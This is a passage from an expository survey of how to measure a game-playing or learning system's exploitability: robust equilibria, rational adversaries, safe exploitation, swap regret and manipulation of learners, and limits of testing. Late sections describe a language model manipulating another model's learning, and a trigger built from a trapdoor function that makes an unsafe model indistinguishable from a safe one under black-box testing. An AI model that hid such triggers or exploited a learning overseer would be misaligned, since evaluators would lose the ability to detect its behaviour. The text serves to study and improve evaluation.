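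| Single player | Against six blueprints | Against six SearchBots |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 22.5% | 5.7% |
| BRBot | 69.3% | 11.1% |
| Trained exploiter | at least 54% | at least 42% (clone) |

The exploiters gained at least 40 percentage points over an equal share against the blueprint and at least 28 against the clone. BRBot scored more against the blueprint, but it faced a version that chose its moves less randomly.

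The clone's 42% is hard to apply to SearchBot. Gray and colleagues think SearchBot is almost certainly far less exploitable, because the clone is a weaker player. That seems likely, since the experts and BRBot both scored below an equal share against SearchBot. But the experts' failure is weak evidence on its own. They played only 35 games against each program and won less than half as much from the blueprint as the trained exploiter did, so they may have missed weaknesses in SearchBot too. Their failure is somewhat stronger evidence because they played SearchBot last, after practising on two other programs.

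In *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020) trained agents by repeatedly approximating best responses to earlier versions. The strongest exploiters searched one turn ahead and evaluated positions with the agent's own network. They had a win rate of 48% against six copies of an agent, and this hardly changed as the agents trained. Another exploiter evaluated positions with a network from a separate training run and had only a few samples of the agents' moves. It did worse as the agents' training went on. Training therefore made the agents harder to exploit for an opponent with little information about them, but probably not for one with full access.

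All these tests put a single outsider among six copies of the same program, so a program could look unexploitable without being safe. The copies could cooperate with anyone who moves as they would and unite against anyone who doesn't. Every exploiter would then fail, but a single copy among six strangers would have no allies. Anthony and colleagues mention a similar effect in research on cooperation, where populations that cooperate conditionally, as in tit-for-tat, can be harder to invade than populations that always cooperate.

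An evaluator can reverse the roles and test one copy of the system against six other players. But if all six work together to destroy it, almost any system will score close to zero, so the test won't distinguish good systems from bad ones. A more informative test must limit what the opponents do.

### Opponents who stay close to expected behaviour

Lanzetti and colleagues limit how far opponents can depart from what the system expects. They place an ambiguity set around the expected behaviour, containing every strategy within a distance ε of it. In a strategically robust equilibrium, each player's strategy has the best worst-case payoff over its ambiguity set. If x is the first player's strategy and y the second's, then x must maximise

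min over y′ within ε of y of u₁(x, y′)

and y must satisfy the same condition for the second player. With ε = 0, the set contains only y, and the definition reduces to Nash equilibrium. When ε is large enough to include every strategy, it gives the security strategies.

The distance comes from optimal transport and measures the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved times how far it moves. In the vehicle example, any two different actions are a distance of 1 apart, so if the vehicle expects the family to wait, a radius of 0.1 covers families that cross up to 10% of the time. Some other measures, such as Kullback–Leibler divergence, can't compare strategies that use different actions, so they couldn't cover a family that is expected to wait but sometimes crosses.

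For a vehicle that expects the family to wait,

worst-case payoff = (1 − ε) × payoff if the family waits + ε × payoff if it crosses

At ε = 0.03, collisions cost a vehicle that maintains its speed 0.03 × 50 = 1.5 on average, which is enough to make slowing down the better choice. Lanzetti and colleagues computed how the equilibria change with the radius:

| Radius | Equilibria (vehicle, family) |
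|---|---|
| Below 0.03 | Maintain, wait; stop, cross; one mixed |
| 0.03 to 0.11 | Slow down, wait; stop, cross; one mixed |
| 0.11 to 0.65 | Slow down, wait |
| 0.66 and above | Stop, wait |

At 0.11, crossing becomes too risky for the family, even though it expects the vehicle to stop. From about 0.66, the vehicle could lose more by slowing down than it would gain, so it stops. Between these values, the only equilibrium is for the vehicle to slow down and the family to wait. Lanzetti and colleagues think most human drivers would also slow down. This pair of choices isn't a Nash equilibrium, because the vehicle would maintain its speed if it were certain the family would wait.

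In two-player zero-sum games, the radius of the ambiguity set does not affect the best payoff a player can guarantee. An equilibrium strategy earns at least the game value v against any opponent. No other strategy can guarantee more, because the ambiguity set always includes the opponent's equilibrium strategy, against which no strategy earns more than v.

In other games, allowing for deviations can even raise the payoffs that both players get when nobody deviates. Lanzetti and colleagues consider an employee who can work or shirk and an employer who can inspect or not. The employee's payoff comes first:

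| | Inspect | Don't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Shirk** | 0, −5 | 10, −10 |
| **Work** | 5, 0 | 5, 5 |

In the Nash equilibrium, the employee shirks half the time and the employer inspects half the time, which gives the employee an average payoff of 5 and the employer −2.5. With a radius of 0.1, the employee allows for inspections being 10 percentage points more common than expected, and the employer does the same for shirking. In the new equilibrium, shirking and inspections each happen 40% of the time, and the average payoffs rise to 5.4 and −1.4. Similarly, in a model of competing firms, each firm produces less to protect itself against overproduction by the others. All the firms earn more, although their customers would pay higher prices.

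The method also covers some coalitions, because the ambiguity set includes joint behaviour as well as separate changes by each opponent. In the game of heads and tails, suppose any change in the other two players' combined choice counts as a distance of 1. They can then shift probability ε from choosing differently to choosing the same, which lowers the third player's guaranteed payoff from 0 to −2ε. At ε = ½ they always match, and the payoff is −1. An evaluator who looked only at how often each opponent plays heads would miss this coordination. For games with many players, *Strategically Robust Aggregative Games* (2026) places the ambiguity set around the players' combined behaviour, such as the total traffic on a road.

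The evaluator chooses the radius and the distances between actions, and a developer who wants a good result can choose a small radius. Basing the radius on data, such as how often people step into the road, would be better. The guarantee no longer applies if an opponent goes beyond the radius. For example, a vehicle designed for a radius of 0.02 could maintain its speed, but if 10% of families crossed, it would lose an average of 5 per encounter from collisions.

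*Robust Equilibria in Continuous Games* (Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025) gives "strategic robustness" another meaning. An equilibrium is strategically robust in this sense if it remains an equilibrium in every game that differs slightly from the original. The paper covers games in which players choose from a continuous range of actions, such as prices, and it measures the difference between two games by the slopes of their payoffs. Measuring it by the payoffs themselves would rule out every equilibrium, since even a tiny ripple in a payoff can be steep enough to make a neighbouring action better.

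An equilibrium can survive small changes in payoffs but not a small chance that the opponent acts differently. When the vehicle maintains its speed and the family waits, each side strictly prefers its own choice, so slightly different payoffs would not upset the equilibrium. But the equilibrium disappears once the vehicle allows for a 3% chance that the family crosses.

### Opponents who have a reason to act as they do

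Another approach excludes opponents whose behaviour makes no sense given their own goals. This matters most in cooperative games, where all players share the same reward. An adversary that trains to minimise its partner's reward can refuse to cooperate. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues call this self-sabotage in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025). Developers learn little from it, because no partner could have done well with such an adversary.

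Lauffer and colleagues require the adversary to be rational, which they define as playing a best response to at least one strategy that its partner could use. The adversary's problem becomes

min over y of u(x, y), where y must be a best response to some x′

Here x is the system's strategy, u is its payoff, and x′ is any strategy the system might have used instead. In a two-player zero-sum game, the restriction does not exclude the opponent's most damaging strategy, because that strategy is a best response to x.

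The restriction can change the result completely in a cooperative game. Lauffer and colleagues give this example, in which both players receive the same payoff:

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| **B** | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

If the column player might choose any move, the row player can guarantee only 0.45, by choosing A and B with equal probability. But E is better for the column player than C or D whatever the row player does, so a rational column player always chooses E and the row player gets 1. A system that always plays A therefore gets a perfect score when tested against a rational column player, although it would get 0 against one who played D by mistake.

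Rational adversaries may still harm themselves, because the definition excludes only behaviour that would be a mistake against every possible partner. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or drive on. Driving on is the best response to a driver who swerves, so it counts as rational. The adversary may therefore drive on even when the system does too, and then both lose 10.

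Searching directly for strategies that satisfy this condition is hard, so Lauffer and colleagues train a second network, the manipulator. The adversary plays with the manipulator and learns only to maximise its own reward. The manipulator learns to play so that the adversary develops habits that will later work badly with the system. To do this, it calculates how its own behaviour will change the adversary's next learning steps. The adversary also occasionally trains with the system, so that the manipulator can't succeed just by leaving the adversary unprepared for that partner. After training, the researchers discard the manipulator and test the adversary with the system.

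They tried this in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare and serve meals together. In a small kitchen, a policy trained by self-play scored 240 when paired with itself but only 4.6 with a rational adversary. The policy had learned to expect both cooks to move around each other clockwise, and the adversary moved anticlockwise. Two cooks who both moved anticlockwise could work together well, so the test exposed a real inability to adapt. By contrast, when two earlier methods trained agents to work badly with unfamiliar partners, the agents sabotaged themselves by standing in front of the plate dispenser so that nobody could finish a dish.

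A rational adversary can also miss a weakness. In another test, players collected red or green coins without seeing each other and earned a reward if their colours matched. A self-play policy earned 0.98 in training and 0.96 with a rational adversary, which suggests that it had almost no weakness. Lauffer and colleagues then trained an adversary to work badly with this policy but well with another agent that was learning at the same time. The policy earned only 0.16 with this adversary. An ordinary adversary reduced every policy's reward to zero by collecting no coins, so those scores could not be used to compare the policies.

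In this approach, the opponent's payoffs limit what it will do, so the evaluator has to know what the opponent wants. A vandal who enjoys ruining meals is also rational, but has different payoffs, and the test doesn't measure how the system would do with such a partner. There is also no proof that the training method always produces rational adversaries, so a low score could come from an adversary that is still sabotaging the game. Watching how the adversary plays can help reveal this.

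### Limiting the loss

A developer can also optimise against the opponent it expects while limiting how much the system loses if that expectation is wrong. Poker researchers developed this idea for opponents who play badly. A full best response to such an opponent wins the most, but it may be very exploitable. *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling* (2014) points out that a best response can even lose to the opponent it was designed for if it relies on an inaccurate model of them.

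*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) introduced the restricted Nash response as a compromise. It assumes the opponent follows a fixed model with probability p and otherwise plays its best response to the system. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) explains how to compute it as an ordinary equilibrium of a larger game. In that game, a chance event first determines whether the opponent must follow the model or may play freely, and only the opponent learns the result.

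Suppose the system expects its opponent to play rock every time in rock-paper-scissors. Solving the larger game gives three possible responses, depending on p:

| Probability p | System's strategy | Payoff if the opponent plays rock | Worst-case payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below ⅓ | ⅓ each | 0 | 0 |
| ⅓ to ⅔ | ⅓ rock, ⅔ paper | ⅔ | −⅓ |
| Above ⅔ | Always paper | 1 | −1 |

The middle strategy wins two thirds as much from the expected opponent as always playing paper does, with a third of the exploitability. But p is an awkward way to control the risk, because raising it from 0.32 to 0.35 increases exploitability from 0 to ⅓, while raising it from 0.35 to 0.65 has no effect.

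In safe exploitation, the developer chooses the acceptable loss directly. The system uses the strategy that earns the most against the model, among all those that guarantee at least v − ρ, where ρ is the allowance. In the same example, with an allowance of 0.1, the system plays rock 33% of the time, paper 43% and scissors 23%. This wins 0.2 per round if the opponent does play rock and loses at most 0.1 if it doesn't. Each extra unit of risk adds two units of gain against the expected opponent up to an allowance of ⅓, and only half a unit beyond that.

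Unlike a guarantee for an ambiguity set, this guarantee covers every strategy the opponent could use, including one that deliberately misleads the system about the opponent's habits. But the allowance applies to each game separately. A poker program with an allowance of 0.05 big blinds per hand could, on average, fall 50 big blinds below its guarantee over 1,000 hands. Some methods adjust the allowance during a match. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* cites work by Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) that takes the history of the match into account.

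The guarantee also requires a strategy whose worst case is known. In large poker games, researchers know neither the game value v nor an exact equilibrium. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) therefore replaces v with the worst-case payoff of the program's existing approximate equilibrium strategy. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) uses a similar floor, even for hands the program plays only to learn about its opponent.

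"Safe" then means at most a little worse than the original strategy, which may itself be very exploitable. A program that started from one of the no-limit bots Lisý and Bowling tested could meet this definition and still lose far more than a player who folds every hand. An evaluator should therefore report the worst-case payoff as well as the allowance. Training an exploiter can't establish the worst-case payoff, because it gives only a lower bound on the possible loss.

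Some of these ideas extend beyond two-player zero-sum games. In *Safe Equilibrium* (2022), Ganzfried considers opponents who each play to hurt the system with some probability and otherwise play a best response. If the system has models of its opponents, it can assume that they follow the models instead of trying to hurt it. This gives a multiplayer version of the restricted Nash response. But a strict limit on losses has to hold even against opponents who would harm themselves. If no loss were allowed, an autonomous vehicle would have to stop every time it saw someone at the roadside, because that person could step in front of it.

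## Systems that keep learning while they are attacked

If a system updates itself after every game, its exploitability changes each time, and even a full list of these values would be a poor predictor of how much it will lose over a series of games.

Suppose a program playing repeated games of rock-paper-scissors chooses its first move at random, with equal probabilities. It then always plays the move that would have scored the most against the opponent's past moves, and breaks ties by a fixed rule. Its opening strategy has an exploitability of 0, but an opponent who knows how it chooses can predict and beat every later move. Suppose instead that the program draws its next move at random after each game and stores it. Every snapshot is then a single move with an exploitability of 1, but the program breaks even on average against anyone who can't read the stored move.

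The evaluator therefore has to measure the learning rule, which is the procedure that sets the system's next strategy based on the history of play. The evaluator also has to allow for an adversary that uses its early moves to influence what the system learns.

### External regret

The usual measure of a learning rule is external regret. It compares the learner's earnings with those of the best single action against the same opponent moves. If the learner played a_t in round t and the opponent played b_t, then after T rounds

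external regret = max over a of [ sum over t of u(a, b_t) ] − sum over t of u(a_t, b_t)

A rule has vanishing regret, or is "no-regret", if its expected regret per round falls to zero or below in the long run, whatever the opponent does. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) shows that no deterministic rule achieves this. An opponent who can predict the learner's action can set that action's payoff to 0 and every other action's payoff to 1. The learner then earns nothing, while at least one action, played every round, would have earned an average of at least ½ per round.

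The learner can solve this problem by randomising. The exponential weights rule gives each action a weight that grows exponentially with the total payoff the action would have earned so far, and chooses each action with probability proportional to its weight. With k actions, payoffs between 0 and h, and a suitable learning rate, the rule's expected regret per round after T rounds is at most 2h√(ln k / T). In rock-paper-scissors, adding 1 to every payoff puts the payoffs between 0 and 2, so h is 2 and the bound after 10,000 rounds is about 0.042.

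In a repeated two-player zero-sum game, vanishing regret is enough to secure the game value v. Let ȳ be the mixture that gives each opponent move its share of the T rounds. By the minimax theorem, some action earns at least v against any mixture, including ȳ. Therefore

learner's average payoff = max over a of u(a, ȳ) − regret/T ≥ v − regret/T

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, use this argument to bound how much an opponent can win, even if the opponent reacts to everything the learner does. A player who uses exponential weights in rock-paper-scissors can therefore expect to lose at most 0.042 per round over 10,000 rounds to an opponent who knows the learning rule.

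The guarantee covers the average result, but the learner's current strategy may never settle. In one of Hartline's examples, two players of a version of rock-paper-scissors take turns switching to the best response and cycle through the same six pairs of moves forever. The frequency of each pair converges to one sixth, but each player's next move is always predictable.

### Policy regret

External regret treats the opponent's moves as fixed, even though the opponent might have moved differently if the learner had. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, illustrate the problem with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players cooperates or defects. Defecting earns more in any single round, whatever the other player does. A tit-for-tat player starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Two tit-for-tat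 players always cooperate and earn 0.6 per round, while two players who always defect earn 0.2.

Yet tit-for-tat has high external regret here, because always defecting would have earned more in every round if the opponent had kept cooperating. In reality, the opponent would have started defecting in the second round, and the defector would have earned only 0.2 per round from then on.

A learner can also keep its external regret low by acting in ways that lower the payoff of every alternative. Suppose that whenever the learner takes a certain action, the adversary makes all actions pay nothing in the next round. A learner that keeps repeating that action has almost no regret, even though it gets the worst possible result.

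Arora, Dekel and Tewari proposed policy regret as a remedy in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*. Let u_t(a_1, …, a_t) be the learner's payoff in round t after it has played the actions a_1 to a_t. External regret compares this payoff with u_t(a_1, …, a_{t−1}, a), as if the learner could change its current action and leave its past as it was. Policy regret changes the past as well:

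policy regret = max over a of [ sum over t of u_t(a, …, a) ] − sum over t of u_t(a_1, …, a_t)

No learning rule can keep policy regret low against every adversary. Suppose the learner has two actions, and the adversary knows which one it is more likely to play first. If the learner plays that action in the first round, it earns 0 in every later round, whatever it does, but if it plays the other, it earns 1 in each. The learner makes the wrong choice with probability at least ½, so its expected policy regret over T rounds is at least (T − 1)/2. Its external regret is zero, because no action after the first round would have changed what it earned.

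Low policy regret becomes possible if the adversary's response depends only on the learner's last m actions. The learner can then choose an action, repeat it for a block of τ rounds, with τ greater than m, and treat the block's average payoff as a single observation. After the first m rounds of a block, the adversary responds as if the learner had always played that action. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the underlying rule has an external regret of at most R(J) over J rounds, then

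policy regret ≤ τ × R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

Longer blocks reduce the share of rounds affected by earlier actions but leave the learner with fewer observations. For EXP3, a rule that uses only the payoff of the action it took, the bound grows as T^(2/3) when the block length τ is chosen well, compared with √T for external regret. With two actions, a million rounds and an adversary that remembers ten actions, blocks of 350 rounds give a bound of 0.087 per round, while the bound on external regret is 0.003.

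In a game, this limit on memory is a stronger assumption than it seems. Liu and colleagues point out that an early deviation can affect play long after m rounds, even if every player has a finite memory. Suppose an opponent in the prisoner's dilemma remembers only the previous round and cooperates only if both players cooperated in it. If the learner defects once, the opponent will defect for ever, because its own defection in each round stops it from cooperating in the next.

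A newer measure compares the learner with strategies that can also respond to the history of play, whereas *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* compared it only with fixed actions. Without limits on memory, the newer measure also grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T, in the worst case. Keeping it low requires limiting the memory of both the opponents and the comparison strategies, and limiting how much those strategies change over time.

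### How an opponent can manipulate a learner

When the game isn't zero-sum, the opponent usually wants to maximise its own payoff rather than minimise the learner's. Deng and colleagues call such an opponent the optimiser. Under a mild condition on the learner's actions, the optimiser can get almost its Stackelberg value, the payoff from its best commitment, against a no-regret learner. It can do this by playing that commitment in every round until the learner finds the best response. Against many common learning rules, the optimiser can do better by changing its play over time.

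The vulnerable rules are "mean-based", which means that they rarely choose an action whose total payoff so far is clearly below the best. Exponential weights is one of them. The following game is based on an example from Deng and colleagues, and each cell gives the optimiser's payoff first:

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

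The optimiser wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, but a learner who expects Bottom prefers Mid. To make Right a best response, the optimiser has to play Top at least half the time, which earns it at most 0 on average. Its Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

Now suppose the learner always plays the action with the highest total so far, and starts with Left. The optimiser plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500:

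| Rounds | Optimiser plays | Learner plays | Totals at the end for Left, Mid, Right | Optimiser earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 50, −500, 0 | 0 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0, −450, 0 | 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | −450, 0, 0 | 900 |

The optimiser earns 0.9 per round. It gives Mid such a large deficit in the first half that the learner doesn't switch to Mid in the second half, even though Mid is then the best action in every round. The same plan works against exponential weights, which moves between actions more gradually.

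External regret doesn't reveal the manipulation. The learner earns 0 in total, and no single action would have earned more over the 1,000 rounds, so its regret is zero.

### Swap regret

Swap regret uses a stricter comparison. It asks how much the learner could have gained by replacing each action, wherever it occurred, with another action of its choice:

swap regret = max over φ of [ sum over t of ( u(φ(a_t), b_t) − u(a_t, b_t) ) ]

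Here φ assigns each action a replacement, which may be the action itself. In the example, replacing Right with Mid would have earned the learner 1 more in each of 450 rounds, so its swap regret is 450, or 0.45 per round.

Blum and Mansour showed how to turn any no-regret rule into one with vanishing swap regret. Their method runs a separate copy of the rule for each action, and each copy recommends what to play in place of its action. The learner plays a mixture of actions that stays the same when every action is replaced as its copy recommends. Each copy weights a round by the probability that the learner gave to its action in that round. In the example, the copy for Right would learn almost entirely from rounds in which the optimiser played Bottom, so it would soon recommend Mid, and the optimiser would lose 2 per round.

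Deng and colleagues prove that an optimiser facing a learner with vanishing swap regret cannot earn more than its Stackelberg value in the long run. If swap regret is close to zero, each action the learner uses often is nearly a best response to the optimiser's average play in the rounds where the learner used it. The optimiser could have earned about as much in those rounds by committing to that average, so it earns at most about its Stackelberg value in each such group of rounds, and therefore overall.

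Any no-regret rule gives this protection to a learner with two actions, because vanishing external regret then implies vanishing swap regret. With more actions, low swap regret is also necessary for protection in every game. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows how to take any rule that can have a swap regret of R and construct a game in which the optimiser earns at least R/2 more than its Stackelberg value.

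The protection can take a long time to take effect. Hartline gives a game in which the learner loses only ε by playing Left when it should play Right, while the optimiser gains 1. An average swap regret of r then lets the optimiser earn r/ε per round, although its Stackelberg value is 0. If ε is 0.01, a swap regret of 0.005 per round lets the optimiser earn 0.5 per round.

Measuring how much an optimiser could gain from a particular rule is also difficult. For mean-based learners, Deng and colleagues describe the optimiser's task as steering the learner's running totals, one for each action, along the most profitable path, but they leave open how to compute that path. An evaluator who tries several plans therefore gets only a lower bound on the possible gain, as with a trained exploiter.

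### Choosing among learning rules

Low swap regret doesn't always benefit the learner. In some games, both sides do better when the learner uses a rule that the optimiser can manipulate. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) also describes games in which, against a no-swap-regret opponent, an ordinary no-regret rule never does worse for the learner than a no-swap-regret rule and sometimes does better.

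In *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024) ask which learning rules a learner can safely reject when it doesn't know the optimiser's payoffs. A rule is Pareto-optimal if no other rule does at least as well against every optimiser and much better against some. They prove that every no-swap-regret rule is Pareto-optimal, but that exponential weights is not Pareto-optimal in some games. There are infinitely many other Pareto-optimal rules, so the criterion doesn't identify a single best one.

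Their proofs describe each rule by its menu, the set of long-run frequencies of action pairs that an optimiser can bring about. In the 1,000-round example, the optimiser produced Top and Left in 50% of rounds, Bottom and Left in 5%, and Bottom and Right in 45%. This outcome isn't on the menu of a no-swap-regret rule, because the learner would have done better by playing Mid whenever it played Right. All no-swap-regret rules have the same menu, and the menu of every other no-regret rule contains it. A developer who can guess the optimiser's payoffs well could start from that menu and add outcomes that would benefit the learner. Later the same year, in *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024), the three researchers showed how to construct a nearly optimal rule for a learner who knows only a probability distribution over the optimiser's payoffs.

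### Sequential games and several learners

Swap regret is harder to define when players have private information or make several moves. Suppose a poker player bets half the time when holding a jack and half the time when holding a king. This could be an equal mixture of "always bet" and "never bet", or of "bet only the jack" and "bet only the king". Both mixtures produce the same behavior with each card, but their swap regret can differ because it depends on what the player would gain by replacing each pure strategy with another.

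In *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025) resolve this with profile swap regret. They consider every way of splitting the average record of play into parts, each with one fixed strategy for the learner and one for the optimiser. For each split, they add up how much the learner could gain by switching to a best response in each part. Profile swap regret is the lowest total across all the splits.

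Keeping profile swap regret low is necessary and sufficient to prevent manipulation in two-player games of this kind, if the learner can see the optimiser's strategies and not just its own payoffs. There is an efficient rule whose profile swap regret grows only as √T. But calculating this regret from a record of play is NP-hard, even in games with private information where each player makes a single move. A developer can therefore guarantee that a rule has low regret, but an outside evaluator who has only the record may have no practical way to check.

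When there are several learners, low swap regret for each is not enough to prevent manipulation. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, call a group of learners jointly non-manipulable if the optimiser gains nothing in the long run by varying its strategy instead of repeating one fixed mixture. In their counterexample, two learners use Blum and Mansour's low-swap-regret method. Each learner wants to match the optimiser's choice of 0 or 1, and the optimiser wants them to choose differently from each other.

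If the optimiser alternates between 0 and 1, both learners stay close to fifty-fifty and choose differently about half the time. If it draws from a fixed mixture, chance produces runs of 0s or 1s that push both learners in the same direction, so they agree more often. The optimiser therefore gains by alternating. The proof guarantees a lasting gain of only about 0.00001 per round, but the true figure may be much larger.

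Collina and colleagues also construct rules that are jointly non-manipulable if all the learners follow them, but these rules have to compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. The researchers prove that no efficient rules can give the same protection in all games and keep external regret low unless there is an efficient way to find Nash equilibria in general, which complexity theorists usually assume there isn't.

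### Robust bidding

Automated bidding for online advertisements is a practical case, because advertisers take part in millions of auctions and the platform may have designed the bidding algorithm. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Suppose there is a single buyer, whose value for the item varies evenly between 0 and 1. If the buyer responds optimally, the seller can earn at most 0.25 per auction on average, by setting a minimum price of 0.5 and selling half the time. But Braverman and colleagues showed in 2018 that a seller can design auctions that take almost all of a mean-based buyer's value, which here averages 0.5 per auction. Even just lowering the minimum price over time can earn the seller more than the best fixed price.

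*Strategically-Robust Learning Algorithms for Bidding in First-Price Auctions* (Kumar, Schneider and Sivan, 2024) proves that online gradient ascent prevents a seller from exploiting how a bidder learns. After each auction, the bidder adjusts its strategy in the direction that would have earned more. Over T auctions, the seller's expected revenue exceeds that of the best fixed price by an amount that grows only as √T.

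A mean-based rule closely related to gradient ascent is vulnerable, and the two differ only in how they handle the limits of the strategy space. Suppose each rule adjusts a number between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.1, starting from 0. After 20 upward steps, gradient ascent has stopped at 1, and it comes down on the first downward step. The mean-based rule has a running total of 2 and plays 1, so it needs ten downward steps before its play starts to change. A similar delay kept the learner from switching to Mid.

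Cai, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?*, show that many other rules work too. They calculate the slope of the buyer's payoff at its current strategy and train the rule as if the payoff were a straight line with that slope. Low regret on these straight-line payoffs limits the seller's revenue. Regret on the real payoffs doesn't guarantee this even when it is negative, because in one of their examples the seller still earns more per auction than it would from the best fixed price, by an amount that doesn't shrink over time. The method also works when the buyer doesn't know how its values are distributed. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) independently reached a similar result for known distributions, and covers several bidders.

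These bidding rules don't explicitly minimise swap regret. This is consistent with the proof that low swap regret is necessary for protection in every game, because the rules only have to be safe in auctions.

### Tests on neural networks

The guarantees against manipulation are theorems about idealised learning rules, and none of them bounds the regret of a large neural network that learns by ordinary reinforcement learning. The theorems typically assume a known, finite set of actions and many rounds, and often that the learner finds out what every action would have earned. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, minimising their version of policy regret led to more cooperation in small games.

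In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested whether one language model could manipulate another that was still learning. Both were copies of Gemma 2 with two billion parameters, trained with PPO. They played repeated two-action games in episodes of 20 rounds. The learner saw only the last pair of moves and updated its weights after every episode. The other model, the shaper, also saw how often each pair of moves had occurred so far. It updated only after five episodes, to maximise its total reward over all of them, which makes it an exploiter in a single game spanning the whole series.

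In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners ended up defecting against each other. The shaper instead steered its opponent into exploitable play, and it also succeeded in chicken and matching pennies. Matching pennies is zero-sum, so a learner with vanishing regret would have secured the game value in the long run. The shaper's success there suggests that the learner's regret was still substantial. One likely reason is that the learner's weights stayed fixed for 20 rounds at a time, so the shaper could exploit a fixed strategy within each episode.

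The models were small, each move was a single token, and the shaper trained against the same kind of learner it later faced. The main experiments compared a shaper with ordinary PPO learners, so they don't show whether a training method designed for low swap regret would have protected the learner.

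## Strategies that nobody has tried

Exploitability is a maximum over every strategy an opponent could use, but tests cover only the strategies somebody has tried. An untested strategy can therefore do more damage than any tested one, as scissors did to "always paper". Only the range of possible payoffs limits how much more. For example, a program might play perfectly but resign if the opponent opens with one particular sequence of ten moves. With 20 moves to choose from each time, there are about 10 trillion sequences, so an evaluator who tries a million of them has about one chance in ten million of finding the flaw. Tests that miss that sequence would give the same results as tests of a perfect program.

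*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) derives lower bounds on an evaluator's error from this problem. If the conditions that trigger bad behaviour occur with probability ε in each test, ruling out that behaviour takes well over 1/ε tests. Choosing each test based on earlier results does not remove this limit. A developer could also build the trigger from a trapdoor function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret. No evaluator with realistic computing power could then tell the unsafe model from a safe one. Access to the model's internals can get around these limits. However, the bounds describe the hardest systems to test, and many real flaws leave hints, like those the Go adversary learned from in games it lost.

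### What could link tested and untested strategies

A claim about untested strategies needs an assumption that connects them with the tested ones, such as smoothness. Suppose the system's loss changes by at most L per unit of distance between strategies, and every strategy lies within a distance r of a tested one. Then no untested strategy can cause a loss more than L × r above the worst tested result. For an attack with two settings between 0 and 1, a grid of 100 tests puts every combination within 0.05 of a tested one on each setting. An attack with 20 settings would need 10²⁰ tests for the same spacing.

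When an opponent shifts 1% of its probability from one action to another, the system's average payoff changes by at most 1% of the payoff range. But the system's payoff against a move the opponent has never made could be anything in that range.

Measured robustness is better evidence about untried strategies when the game is finite and its rules are known, because an algorithm can then account for every strategy without playing each one. The exact best-response calculation does this, and certificates can do it from part of the game tree. Finiteness alone helps little, because even a small poker game has far too many pure strategies to test individually.

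Evaluators can also assume that the attacker has limited computation. If they search with far more computation than any attacker will have and find no exploit, an attacker who uses similar methods will probably fail too. But an attacker may have a better algorithm or start from someone else's exploit. In Go, starting from an existing exploit reduced the computation needed for an attack by more than 90%. There may also be many attackers. If 1,000 attackers each have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%.

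The last candidate is a known distribution of attacks. Statistical methods then give precise answers, but only for that distribution. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimated how often random strings of text make language models produce runaway responses of at least 20,000 tokens (the word fragments that these models read and write). They drew the strings from distributions based on how particular models represent tokens. For one of Nvidia's Nemotron models, the estimated probability was 54.5% under one distribution and 0.93% under another. Neither estimate gives the failure rate against an attacker who uses a third distribution.

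### Known options, too many to search

An evaluator can miss a strategy because there are too many to search, because nobody has thought of it, or because the evaluator wrote down the wrong game. These problems need different remedies, although people often treat them as one. For example, more computing power helps only when the evaluator already knows the options.

The time needed to find a best response in a game written out as a tree grows in proportion to the number of positions. But a short set of rules can define an enormous tree, so theorists study games in a compact form, such as a circuit that computes the payoffs. Ahunbay, Goldberg and colleagues explain in *Avoiding the Worst* (2026) that a full payoff table can be exponentially large, so measuring hardness against its size would reveal little about what is feasible.

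One can easily construct a compact game in which best responses are hard to find. In one such game, the system asks its opponent 100 yes-or-no questions and loses if the answers satisfy a given list of logical conditions. Anyone can check one set of answers quickly, but there are about 10³⁰ possible sets. Finding a winning set is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-hard. An efficient method that worked for every such list would also solve many other problems for which nobody knows an efficient method.

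*Contested Logistics* (2024) proves the same kind of hardness for a less artificial game, in which one side moves supplies through a network against an opponent. Finding one side's best response is NP-hard even when the other side plays a known mixture of fixed plans. The paper also notes that in some classes of games equilibria are easy to compute but best responses are hard, while in others the reverse is true. So researchers who can solve a game may still be unable to measure how exploitable another strategy is.

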